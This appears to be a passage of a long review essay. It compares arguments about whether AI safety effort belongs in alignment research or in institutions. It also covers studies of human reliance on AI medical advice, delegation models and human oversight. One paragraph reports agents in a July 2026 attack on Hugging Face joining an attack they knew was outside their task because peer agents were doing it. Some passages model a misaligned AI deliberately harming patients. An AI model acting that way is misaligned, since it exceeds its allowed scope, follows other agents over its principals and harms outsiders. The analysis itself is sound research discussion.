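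Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful agent does not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users. The experiments with teams of Claude agents partly support his view, since agents that behaved well alone did worse together. But those agents worked on a shared job for one employer, so the experiments are weak evidence about rival agents with different owners.

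### Does reliability research only bring release forward?

Critch scored robustness research at 1 out of 10 for two reasons. He thought companies would mostly use it to release products sooner, and that people in the area rarely considered how society works and so failed to see the consequences of what they helped to build.

Whether the first reason holds depends on how companies decide to release. Suppose a developer scores an assistant on reliability and speed. Both scores start at 4 points, and ordinary work adds 1 point to each every month. A new robustness method then adds 2 points to reliability at once.

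| The developer releases when... | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| reliability reaches 7 | month 3, reliability 7 | month 1, reliability 7 |
| reliability and speed add up to 14 | month 3, reliability 7 | month 2, reliability 8 |

Under the fixed threshold, users get an equally reliable assistant two months earlier. Critch confirmed in the comments that he had more or less assumed this. The commenter found the second rule more plausible, since companies trade off several qualities. Under that rule, half of the improvement remains, and the developer releases a slightly slower but more reliable assistant one month early.

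Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real release decisions that one can treat it as the only factor. To see how his argument depends on this, suppose the developer in the example values a point of reliability as much as *w* points of speed, and both still improve by a point a month. A method that adds *g* points of reliability then brings release forward by *wg*/(*w* + 1) months and makes the released product *g*/(*w* + 1) points more reliable. When *w* is 1, the 2-point method brings release forward by one month and adds one point of reliability, as in the table. When *w* is 9, it brings release forward by 1.8 months and adds only 0.2 points.

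The two positions are ends of a scale, and we can't tell from either man's argument where real companies fall on it. This probably varies by product. A company selling a device that doses patients has to care more about reliability than one selling a tool for drafting emails.

Both rules also ignore what happens after release. If the developer keeps improving the product at the same rate, users in month 3 have an assistant with a reliability of 9 with the method and 7 without it. The downsides of the method are then the extra exposure in the first months and the time society loses to prepare. Critch was mainly worried about preparation, especially the time needed for international treaties on AI. Losing that time matters only if governments would use it. In a later essay, he wrote that he was happy with how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-4, because it helped the public come to grips with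 AI. He added that faster development could sometimes make humanity safer. These remarks make it less obvious that releasing sooner is harmful, though they do not refute his earlier argument.

### The direct case for alignment

In the 2020 post, Critch extended the argument about robustness to alignment as a whole. He called alignment research generally unhelpful to existential safety, because it too would speed up the release of powerful systems. He saw two main ways it might help. Alignment could serve as a metaphor for steering AI's effects on the whole world, or someone could use aligned AI to police dangerous technology. He disliked the second idea because he considered it close to taking over the world to make it safer.

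The commenter thought he had missed the most direct way. AI systems may end up pursuing things that nobody wants, which could be disastrous if they are much more competent than people. That becomes less likely if developers can better control what their systems pursue. This argument assumes that developers currently lack that control and would be willing to use better methods if they had them, but it doesn't depend on a theory of world government.

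Critch did not deny this danger, but he put the largest share of his estimated risk on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators, so he thought additional work on those problems was more valuable. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that companies already have strong incentives to align their products, but he still put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. Another commenter feared that companies would do just enough alignment work to pass internal review and avoid lawsuits.

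Critch also proposed that researchers anticipate what the public will demand of AI companies in the next 10 to 30 years and show that the demands are feasible. A company finds it harder to call a rule impossible when someone has published a method for meeting it. A reader who had worked for a medical equipment company objected that regulators in that industry already require a long paper trail, audit it, and can keep a product off the market, and that regulators could do the same for other AI products without any new technique. If so, there is a strong case for accountability but less reason to do more technical research on it.

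### Who uses the research

In his later essay, Critch claimed more broadly that any technical advance can be dangerous, depending on who receives it. For example, someone can ask an obedient AI to help build a dangerous one, and interpretability helps developers understand their models and therefore improve them faster. He argued that researchers who want their work to help need a *social model*, an account of who will use the work and for what.

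Several readers accepted that alignment research has harmful uses but denied that this makes it a bad choice. If accidents with misaligned AI are a much larger danger than misuse of obedient AI, work on obedience helps on average, even if nobody knows exactly who will use it. Critch's claim also applies to deployment research. A study of when doctors trust an AI system could help a hospital prevent mistakes, or help a vendor make a poor product more persuasive. Critch himself had noticed research on human-robot interaction that aimed to deceive people. His claim is a good reason for researchers in any field to consider who will use their work, but it is not a basis for choosing a field.

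Michael Nielsen, a scientist known for his work on quantum computing, went further and questioned alignment as a goal. He assumed someone had built artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task and can also act in the physical world. Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power such an AI would give to anyone who has it, including the power to make weapons that only a few states can make now. He thinks the many people who argue about whether the AI would escape human control misplace the danger.

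Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks the AI for help with a pandemic virus. A well-aligned commercial product would refuse. But he argues that armies, open-source developers and people who prize unrestricted inquiry will each want a different line between acceptable and forbidden knowledge. Developers can also reuse techniques for building safe models to build less safe ones. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model much more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangerous capabilities and leaves the world just as vulnerable to them. He would put more effort into institutions, laws, norms and defensive technology.

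One reply is that developers could align a superintelligence to avoid any technology that human institutions cannot handle. Physicists conceived of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone discovered fission, so an AI should be able to foresee some dangers too. But this would work only for AIs whose owners accept the restriction, which is the difficulty Nielsen started with. A second reply, which is harder to answer, is that if companies put AIs in charge of robots and infrastructure, the AIs could cut off people's basic needs without inventing a new weapon. Laws against pandemic viruses would not help in that case, and the AIs' goals would matter a great deal.

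### Safety as permanent institutional work

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion with an argument that relies less on superintelligence. He describes safety as a task that institutions will never finish. He asks how likely it is that the people who cause an AI catastrophe will have been following what experts at the time considered best practice. If that is unlikely, improving best practice may do less good than getting people to follow it.

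An alignment researcher replied with an analogy from biology. Some laboratories handle dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, but inventing better containment was still not a waste of time. Someone has to invent the precautions, someone else has to make laboratories use them, and others may campaign to stop the riskiest experiments. He thought that avoiding extinction similarly requires either never building superintelligence or both finding adequate alignment methods and ensuring that people use them. He also denied that alignment researchers think their work is sufficient, since nearly all those he could think of regularly discuss governance.

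Casper agreed that alignment solutions should exist. He said he was addressing leading AI companies and their allies, who he thought gave alignment more attention than its usefulness warranted. He also thought it more likely than not that existing alignment methods were good enough. His critic expected future AI to differ from today's in ways that would make alignment much harder. This seems to be their underlying disagreement, because if Casper is right about the methods, the analogy with containment is much weaker. Laboratories would already have the equipment and would mainly need to use it.

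A third researcher said that he worked on technical safety because he was best at it, but gave almost all his donations to AI governance. Where the field needs effort does not settle what any one person should do, since a good mathematician, for example, might contribute little as a hospital safety officer.

In a 2026 essay, a cybersecurity practitioner criticised the "factory-gate fallacy", the belief that safety work ends where developers build the model, so people who understand AI safety should mostly work at the companies that build AI. He compared AI with nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, medicines and nuclear power, and found that operators in all of them need their own safety staff. Since 2011, for example, US banking regulators have expected a bank that relies on a financial model to manage the risk that the model is wrong, even if an outside firm built it. The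 bank needs informed people, independent of the model's owners, to challenge it.

Under this approach, the hospital would employ people who can test the assistant on its own patients' records, limit what it may do, and investigate its mistakes. A vendor cannot easily do this from outside. The essay also warns that organisations are hiring for governance faster than for technical skill. It cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals in which about half of those working on AI governance were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments.

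The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that operators should come before manufacturers. Aircraft makers do a great deal of safety engineering before an airline flies anything. The essay accepts that some jobs belong at AI companies, including interpretability work that needs access to a model's internals and monitoring that requires seeing attacks across all customers. It also recognises the best reply to its argument, which is that even if hospitals need safety staff, the next highly specialised researcher may do more good at an AI company, where one improvement reaches every customer. But a company can improve only what it can observe, and it knows little about how a particular hospital ward uses its product.

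### Großmann's three claims

Most of these writers treat alignment as a worthwhile problem that gets too much attention. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that developers cannot make AI safe to use by aligning it once, though many people hope they can. He argues in three steps, supposing at each new step that the previous obstacle is gone.

Großmann imagines an AI in 2000 that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, exactly as its developers wanted. If language models later did severe harm, someone judging by results could call that AI misaligned. Großmann thinks this approach makes "misalignment" a label for any bad outcome, so researchers should decide in advance what an AI should be aligned to. But people disagree about values, they reveal them imperfectly, and their values change, partly because of AI. For example,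 if a hospital trains an assistant on what its doctors want this year, using the assistant may change what they want.

This is a serious problem for aligning AI with "human values" as a whole, but it matters less for narrower targets. For example, a hospital can specify in advance that a summary must include recorded allergies without first settling questions of moral philosophy. Großmann accepts that developers can specify and achieve such targets under restricted conditions.

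He also argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, even with a fixed target. He cites proofs that verifying certain properties of sufficiently expressive systems is undecidable, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. A finite number of tests cannot certify how a system will behave on unlimited possible inputs, and training relies on examples or reward scores that only approximate what people want.

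The proofs concern worst cases, as Großmann himself says. Similar limits apply to ordinary computer programs, yet engineers still verify particular programs by restricting what they can do. Institutions don't come with guarantees either, and the lack of one is no more a reason to give up on alignment than to give up on medical review boards.

His better argument is that rare failures add up at scale. Critch had worked through similar arithmetic in 2020. If AI systems perform an operation a million times and a single failure would be catastrophic, each operation must have about a 99.99994% chance of being safe to give even a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55). This assumes that failures are independent and that nobody catches one in time. It is a reason to add safeguards outside the model, but an equally good reason to make models more reliable, which is work that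 Critch scored 1 out of 10.

Finally, Großmann argues that harm can follow even when a system meets its target. In predictive policing, one of his examples, software sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime there, and the software uses those observations to send still more. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. He also points to institutions that rely on effort to limit demand. A public body could cope with objections when each took someone an evening to write, but AI can produce hundreds with almost no effort, and each user's assistant may be doing what its user asked.

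Großmann also cites experiments on groups of agents, including the study of AI organisations by Shen, Zhu and colleagues. He concedes that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned at the start. The experiments show that safety training for individual agents does not ensure good behaviour in a group, but this is weaker than his claim that alignment itself would be insufficient. The policing example supports that claim better, because the software does its assigned job and the harm comes from the data its decisions produce.

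He still wants alignment research, but as a complement to political and institutional measures, and he worries that people will delay those measures while they wait for a solution that may never come. The warning is fair for anyone who plans to wait, but it has less force against researchers like Casper's critic, who want both kinds of work now.

### How capable and how independent AI becomes

These arguments rest on quite different expectations about AI, so a reader cannot simply add them together.

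| Argument | What it needs to be true of AI | What it needs to be true of people |
|---|---|---|
| Better reliability mainly speeds up release (Critch) | Reliability is what holds products back | Companies release at a nearly fixed standard, and society would use a delay well |
| The danger lies in many parties interacting (Critch and Krueger) | Many capable systems act for different owners | Markets and laws do not protect outsiders in time |
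| Alignment does not remove the danger (Nielsen) | AI far exceeds human ability and makes dangerous technology easier to build | Some people will want it without safeguards |
| Institutions deserve more of the effort (Casper) | Existing alignment methods are nearly good enough and stay so | Those in charge often ignore good practice |
| Safety staff belong where people use AI (the factory-gate essay) | Risks depend heavily on the workplace; no great advance is necessary | Employers will give those staff real authority |
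| Alignment gives no general guarantee (Großmann) | Systems act at scale in open-ended settings | Some people treat alignment as a permanent solution |

Nielsen's argument for putting deployment first gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, while Casper's gets weaker if more capable systems are harder to align. The factory-gate essay's argument doesn't depend on predictions about future AI, because today's hospital assistant can already omit a patient's allergy.

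How independently AI systems act matters at least as much. When an assistant only drafts notes, a doctor can reject a bad one, and it makes sense to study whether she does. If agents act for weeks without anyone checking, there may be no one able to reject a bad action, and safety depends more on what the agents pursue. Critch's concern about interacting systems also becomes more serious, but his remedies are mostly rules and technical standards for those systems rather than better support for one supervisor.

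The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign a failure to one field. According to Großmann, investigators at METR, which evaluates AI systems, called it a misalignment incident. OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was outside their intended task and took part anyway. One of them wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". An alignment researcher could reasonably want to train agents to stop at that point, while a deployment researcher would ask why the agents could reach a real company's systems and who could have stopped them.

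## How people use AI advice, and when a person and an AI do better together

When an AI only gives advice, a good decision depends on four steps. The user describes the problem, the system answers, the user interprets the answer, and the user then accepts or rejects it. If each step goes right 90% of the time when the earlier ones have, the whole exchange goes right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

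### From question to decision

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models tell patients what care they need, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health care provider.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, an Oxford-led randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2025), 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios, tried to name the underlying condition, and decided what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. The researchers also tested the models alone on the same scenarios.

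| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The transcripts showed that users often left out symptoms the model needed. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition, but often among several suggestions, and many users did not include it in their final answer.

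The participants were acting out written scenarios, and someone with real chest pain may describe it better than someone who has read about it. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but they still depend on what the user tells them. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports how six models judged the urgency of 60 medical cases. Answering in free text, the models were right in 84.7% of the cases that included objective data and in 72.6% of those that gave only symptoms. No users took part, so the gap can't be due to users misreading or rejecting answers.

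*CARE-Bench* concludes that the best reply to a vague question may be to ask a few targeted questions and give brief safety precautions, rather than a long answer that mixes self-care tips with emergency warnings. The second of the two clinical deployments that Vishwarupe and colleagues described works much like this.

Users with medical training may get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model correctly diagnosed granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, and none of the others did. Medical students know which details matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis. But these figures only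 compare students with and without a model, so they don't show whether the students added anything to the model's own answers.

### Appropriate reliance

Researchers have studied the last step, accepting or rejecting the answer, more than any other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues define *appropriate reliance* as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. People can fail at this through *over-reliance*, which is accepting wrong advice, or *under-reliance*, which is rejecting correct advice.

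One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong dose from an AI even though the correct one is on the chart in front of her. If she had no way to check the dose, the usual measures would still count this as over-reliance, but the remedy would be to give her the chart. Causes of under-reliance include a general dislike of algorithmic advice and overconfidence in one's own judgement.

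Researchers usually measure these failures by having people make each decision twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. Suppose a doctor does this for 100 patients.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90 | 10 |
| Doctor right at first | 74 | 6 |
| Doctor right after the advice | 86 | 3 |

A simple count would credit her with appropriate reliance in all 86 cases where she and the AI were both right. But in 74 of them she already had the answer, so the advice may have made no difference. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which the advice could have changed the outcome. They use two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also sets out:

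- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice.
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

The doctor was wrong at first in 16 of the cases where the AI was right, and she switched to the AI's answer in 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 0.75. She was right at first in 6 of the cases where the AI was wrong, and she kept her answer in 3 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 0.5.

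Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on the AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured behaviour directly. Ten used the simple count and ten used the ratios, which makes their results hard to compare. Twenty studied novices, and seven only simulated the AI. Doctors who work with the same system every day may behave differently.

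*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that Schemmer and colleagues' definition also mixes up how often a person follows advice with how well she can tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a doctor's own judgement is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. If she can't tell when the AI is wrong, her best policy is to accept all its advice, which makes her right 90% of the time. By the definition, she does not rely on the AI appropriately, because she can't tell its good advice from its bad, even though she is following the best policy available to her.

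If she instead rejects one answer in ten at random and uses her own judgement, she is right 89% of the time. If she could spot every wrong answer and use her own judgement only then, she would be right 98% of the time. Persuading her to trust the AI more would gain one percentage point, while helping her recognise its mistakes could gain up to eight more.

### When the pair beats the AI

For *complementarity*, the pair has to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. To compare it with the AI, let *p* be the probability that the AI's advice is right. Let *a* be the probability of a right final decision when the advice is right, and *c* the probability of a right final decision when the advice is wrong. The pair is right with probability

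p·a + (1 − p)·c

The AI alone is right with probability *p*, so the pair beats it only if

(1 − p)·c > p·(1 − a)

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects a mistake by the AI, and the right side is the share in which she changes a right answer from the AI to a wrong one. The doctor in the table corrected three mistakes and introduced four. The AI's help raised her correct decisions from 80 to 89, but the AI alone would have made 90.

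If an AI is right 90% of the time and a doctor ends up right in 95% of those cases, she introduces 4.5 errors per 100 patients (0.90 × 0.05). The AI makes 10 errors, so she has to correct more than 4.5 of them for the two together to do better than the AI alone, which means *c* must exceed 0.45.

If the AI improves to 99% accuracy and *a* stays at 0.95, she introduces 4.95 errors per 100 patients, while the AI makes only one. Even if she repaired every one of the AI's mistakes, the pair would be right 95.05% of the time, compared with 99% for the AI alone, so no value of *c* is high enough for the pair to do better. The next table shows how much right advice a person can spoil before the pair does worse than the AI alone, if she repairs half of the AI's mistakes.

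| The AI is right | Right advice the person can spoil before the pair falls behind |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 5.6% |
| 95% of the time | 2.6% |
| 99% of the time | 0.5% |

As models improve, a person and an AI usually do better together, because the person starts from better advice. But it becomes harder for her to improve on that advice, and she may also start to treat it differently. A doctor who sees that an AI is nearly always right will probably reject less of its good advice, but she may also catch fewer of its mistakes.

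Hospitals may still have reason to keep human review once a model reaches 99% accuracy, because the formula counts all errors equally and some do more harm than others. Suppose the doctor corrects half of that AI's mistakes but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 10,000 cases she corrects 50 errors and introduces 495, so her review is worthwhile only if a corrected error would have done about ten times as much harm as an introduced one. This could well be true if the AI's mistakes are missed cases of sepsis and hers are unnecessary blood tests.

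A hospital could also have her review only the doubtful cases. Suppose the AI gets 10 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the software flags 50 answers that include 8 of those errors. With the same skill as before, she would fix 4 errors and introduce about 2 by reviewing only the flagged answers, compared with fixing 5 and introducing about 50 by reviewing all 1,000. The benefit depends on the flags catching the errors, and they might miss those the model makes with high confidence.

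The value of *p* also has to come from real use, where people often leave out symptoms, as they did in Bean's trial.

### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and both together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people working with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

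How well the pair did depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair fell 0.27 short of the better of the two working alone. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair came out 0.19 ahead. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines inspiration with routine filling-in, which the person and the AI can naturally divide between them. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

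Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the pair beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly, because the AI was equally accurate in two of the tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
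| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Given these numbers, the formula implies that to finish at 69% on the hotel reviews, participants must have replaced at least 5% of the AI's right answers with wrong ones. To reach 90% on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which fits both results.

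Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, pairs did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The problem has therefore persisted with more capable models, as the formula would lead us to expect. The AI also outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two did about equally well on creation tasks.

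AI agents carried out this second review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Its designers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also slightly biased against the pairs. In a small experiment, either the person or the AI may score well by luck, and the pair is then compared with that lucky score. This could explain part of the shortfall, though probably not results like those on the hotel reviews.

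The evidence from medicine is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. Only two measured diagnostic accuracy, and their combined results were compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together did not always do better than the AI.

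*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test in ordinary care. It took place at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinics where clinicians had made fewer errors with an AI tool in an earlier comparison. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers an almost identical tool and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was still compatible with no effect. But expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of the clinicians who had the tool.

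Experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They rated its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Even if these groups overlapped as little as possible, in at least 439 of the 1,000 cases a clinician did not fully follow sound advice and had no good reason.

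This looks much more like under-reliance than automation bias. It may help explain why better advice did not clearly lead to healthier patients, but there was also little room for improvement because most patients at these clinics recover anyway. The clinicians might also have had reasons that the experts could not see in the records, such as a patient being unable to afford a test.

### Remedies

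People both accept bad advice and reject good advice, so a remedy has to help them tell the two apart. Only changing how often they agree with the AI reduces one error but increases the other. Designers have most often tried adding explanations, hoping that users will notice when the AI's reasons are bad. But an explanation can also make bad advice more convincing.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong advice by similar amounts. This improved appropriate reliance overall, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell right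 advice from wrong.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off in using examples to explain AI advice. Participants who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch to correct advice than those who saw only which features the AI had used, but less likely to resist wrong advice than those who saw no explanation. The size of both effects was uncertain, ranging from almost nothing to more than 20%.

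This may explain an apparent conflict between the two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues. In 2024 they found that explanations made no significant difference, but in 2026 they found that people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. If explanations mainly make people agree with the AI more, people will gain from them whenever the AI is better than they are, without getting any better at finding its mistakes.

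Showing users the underlying evidence may affect their reliance on an AI differently from showing them its explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more, while those who used the evidence more reported relying on it less. These are only correlations, and sceptical people may be more inclined to check the evidence. Still, a hospital assistant that links each statement to the relevant line of the record gives the doctor something to check it against.

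Showing users the AI's confidence level has not clearly helped so far, although it should help them decide which answers to doubt. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, and Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the methods that made no difference to appropriate reliance. Confidence levels can help only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and the user responds to the difference.

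Methods that make people think before they see or accept the advice, known as cognitive forcing, have done better. A common version has users commit to their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance. But as *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out, cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

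Whether deciding first helps the pair depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose that it raises *c* from 0.30 to 0.50 and lowers *a* from 0.97 to 0.94. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the pair's accuracy rises by 3.9 percentage points. With one that is right 90% of the time, it falls by 0.7 points, even though the user catches many more of the AI's mistakes. If an experiment reported only over-reliance, the remedy would look successful in both cases.

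Most experiments also can't show how deciding before seeing the advice affects people, because all their participants do so. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants decided first so that the researchers could use that answer to calculate their measures. The results may not apply in a clinic either, where the advice often appears before the doctor has made up her mind.

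Dividing the work may be more promising than helping one person check all of it. For example, an assistant could search a long record for drug interactions while the doctor examines the patient and decides on treatment. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. By 2026, divided work was associated with better results, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. They caution that the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways, and they did not correct for their many comparisons.

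### When to hand over the decision

If a doctor's review makes decisions worse on average, a hospital may consider letting the AI make some of them alone. The formula is not enough to decide this, because it leaves out the AI's goals and how much harm each mistake does. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) treat delegation as a choice made under uncertainty about the agent's beliefs and values. They consider the agent's accuracy, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

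They distinguish delegating every possible decision from delegating decisions of a particular kind. Delegating everything is very demanding even if the agent shares the person's values, because it requires *total trust*. If she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must then expect it to be at least t herself, for every quantity and every threshold. In symbols,

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

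where E_π is her expectation and E is the agent's. If the agent's values may differ from hers, she also has to agree with its ranking of the options once she learns what it believes and wants. Few people could say this of an AI, or of a colleague.

For a particular kind of decision, the agent only has to do better on average. In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own she should open it, which earns her 2 on average. Bob can rule out one amount that isn't in the box before he decides. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would earn her 2.33 on average, so she should let him decide.

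But Bob is biased. Half the time he values opening the box 4 points more than Alice does, and half the time 3 points less. His decisions then earn her only 1.92 points on average, so she does better without him. If his values were off by less than one point in either direction, he would make the same choices as an unbiased Bob. Imperfect alignment does harm only when it changes a decision, and how often that happens depends on the decisions the agent faces.

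Reach can matter more than accuracy or alignment. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Bob has access to two good boxes that Alice doesn't. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.90, so she could delegate to him for a fee of 1 and still come out ahead. Reach can also make delegation much worse. An assistant that can send prescriptions as well as suggest them can save time, but it can also do harm that one limited to suggestions could not.

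Herrmann and colleagues assume that Alice can put probabilities on Bob's biases. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers someone who doesn't know whether an AI is aligned and weighs the best possible outcome against the worst. In the paper's model, a treatment helps some patients and harms others. A hospital knows the success rate in each group of patients but not which individuals will benefit. It can limit the information it gives the AI and fix how many patients in each group the AI may treat.

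Suppose treatment would help 90 patients in a group of 100 and harm the other 10. If each success counts +1 and each harm −1, treating everyone scores 80. A hospital could instead give an AI full information and have it choose 90 patients to treat. An aligned AI would choose the right 90 and score 90. A misaligned one would treat all 10 who would be harmed and 80 of the others, and score 70. In a group where treatment helps only half and harms the rest, treating everyone or no one scores 0, while an AI that chooses 50 patients could score anywhere from −50 to +50.

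With full information, the possible gain in each group equals the possible loss. Fudenberg and Liang show that a cautious hospital can do better than this by limiting what the AI knows. Where treatment rarely works, the AI should be free to learn who will almost certainly benefit, but the hospital may want to keep it from learning who will almost certainly be harmed, because a misaligned AI could fill its quota with those patients. A cautious hospital would also start by delegating decisions for groups where treatment works about half the time, since its own knowledge helps least there. It would extend delegation to other groups only if it accepted more risk.

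People often miss individual mistakes, so it helps that neither control depends on a doctor noticing them. The hospital does need to know how well a treatment works in each group, which it often will for common illnesses but much less often for rare ones.

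## How well people supervise AI systems that act

*Human oversight* is a person's duty and ability to notice, stop or correct what a system does. It is much harder to exercise over actions than over advice. A doctor who rejects an AI system's bad advice loses only the time she spent reading it, but an AI agent may have sent the prescription or deleted the file before anyone looks.

Suppose the hospital lets its assistant renew prescriptions overnight, and it renews a drug at a dose that has become dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing. The doctor on duty has to notice this renewal among all the others, understand what is wrong with it, and have the time and authority to stop it. She also has to correct it without cancelling something the patient needs. The patient may be harmed if any of these steps fails.

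### Why watching a machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of why people struggle with supervising automated systems. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks they could not automate, which usually include watching for failures and taking over when one happens.

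People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

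Trust, like inattention, can keep people from intervening. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. The column calls this an example of automation bias, which it says can persist even when people have been warned.

An overseer who notices a problem may still misunderstand it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of this water, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. They had the authority to act, but shutting off the pumps made the emergency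 worse.

Understanding also takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that understanding when the alarm sounds. She concluded that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

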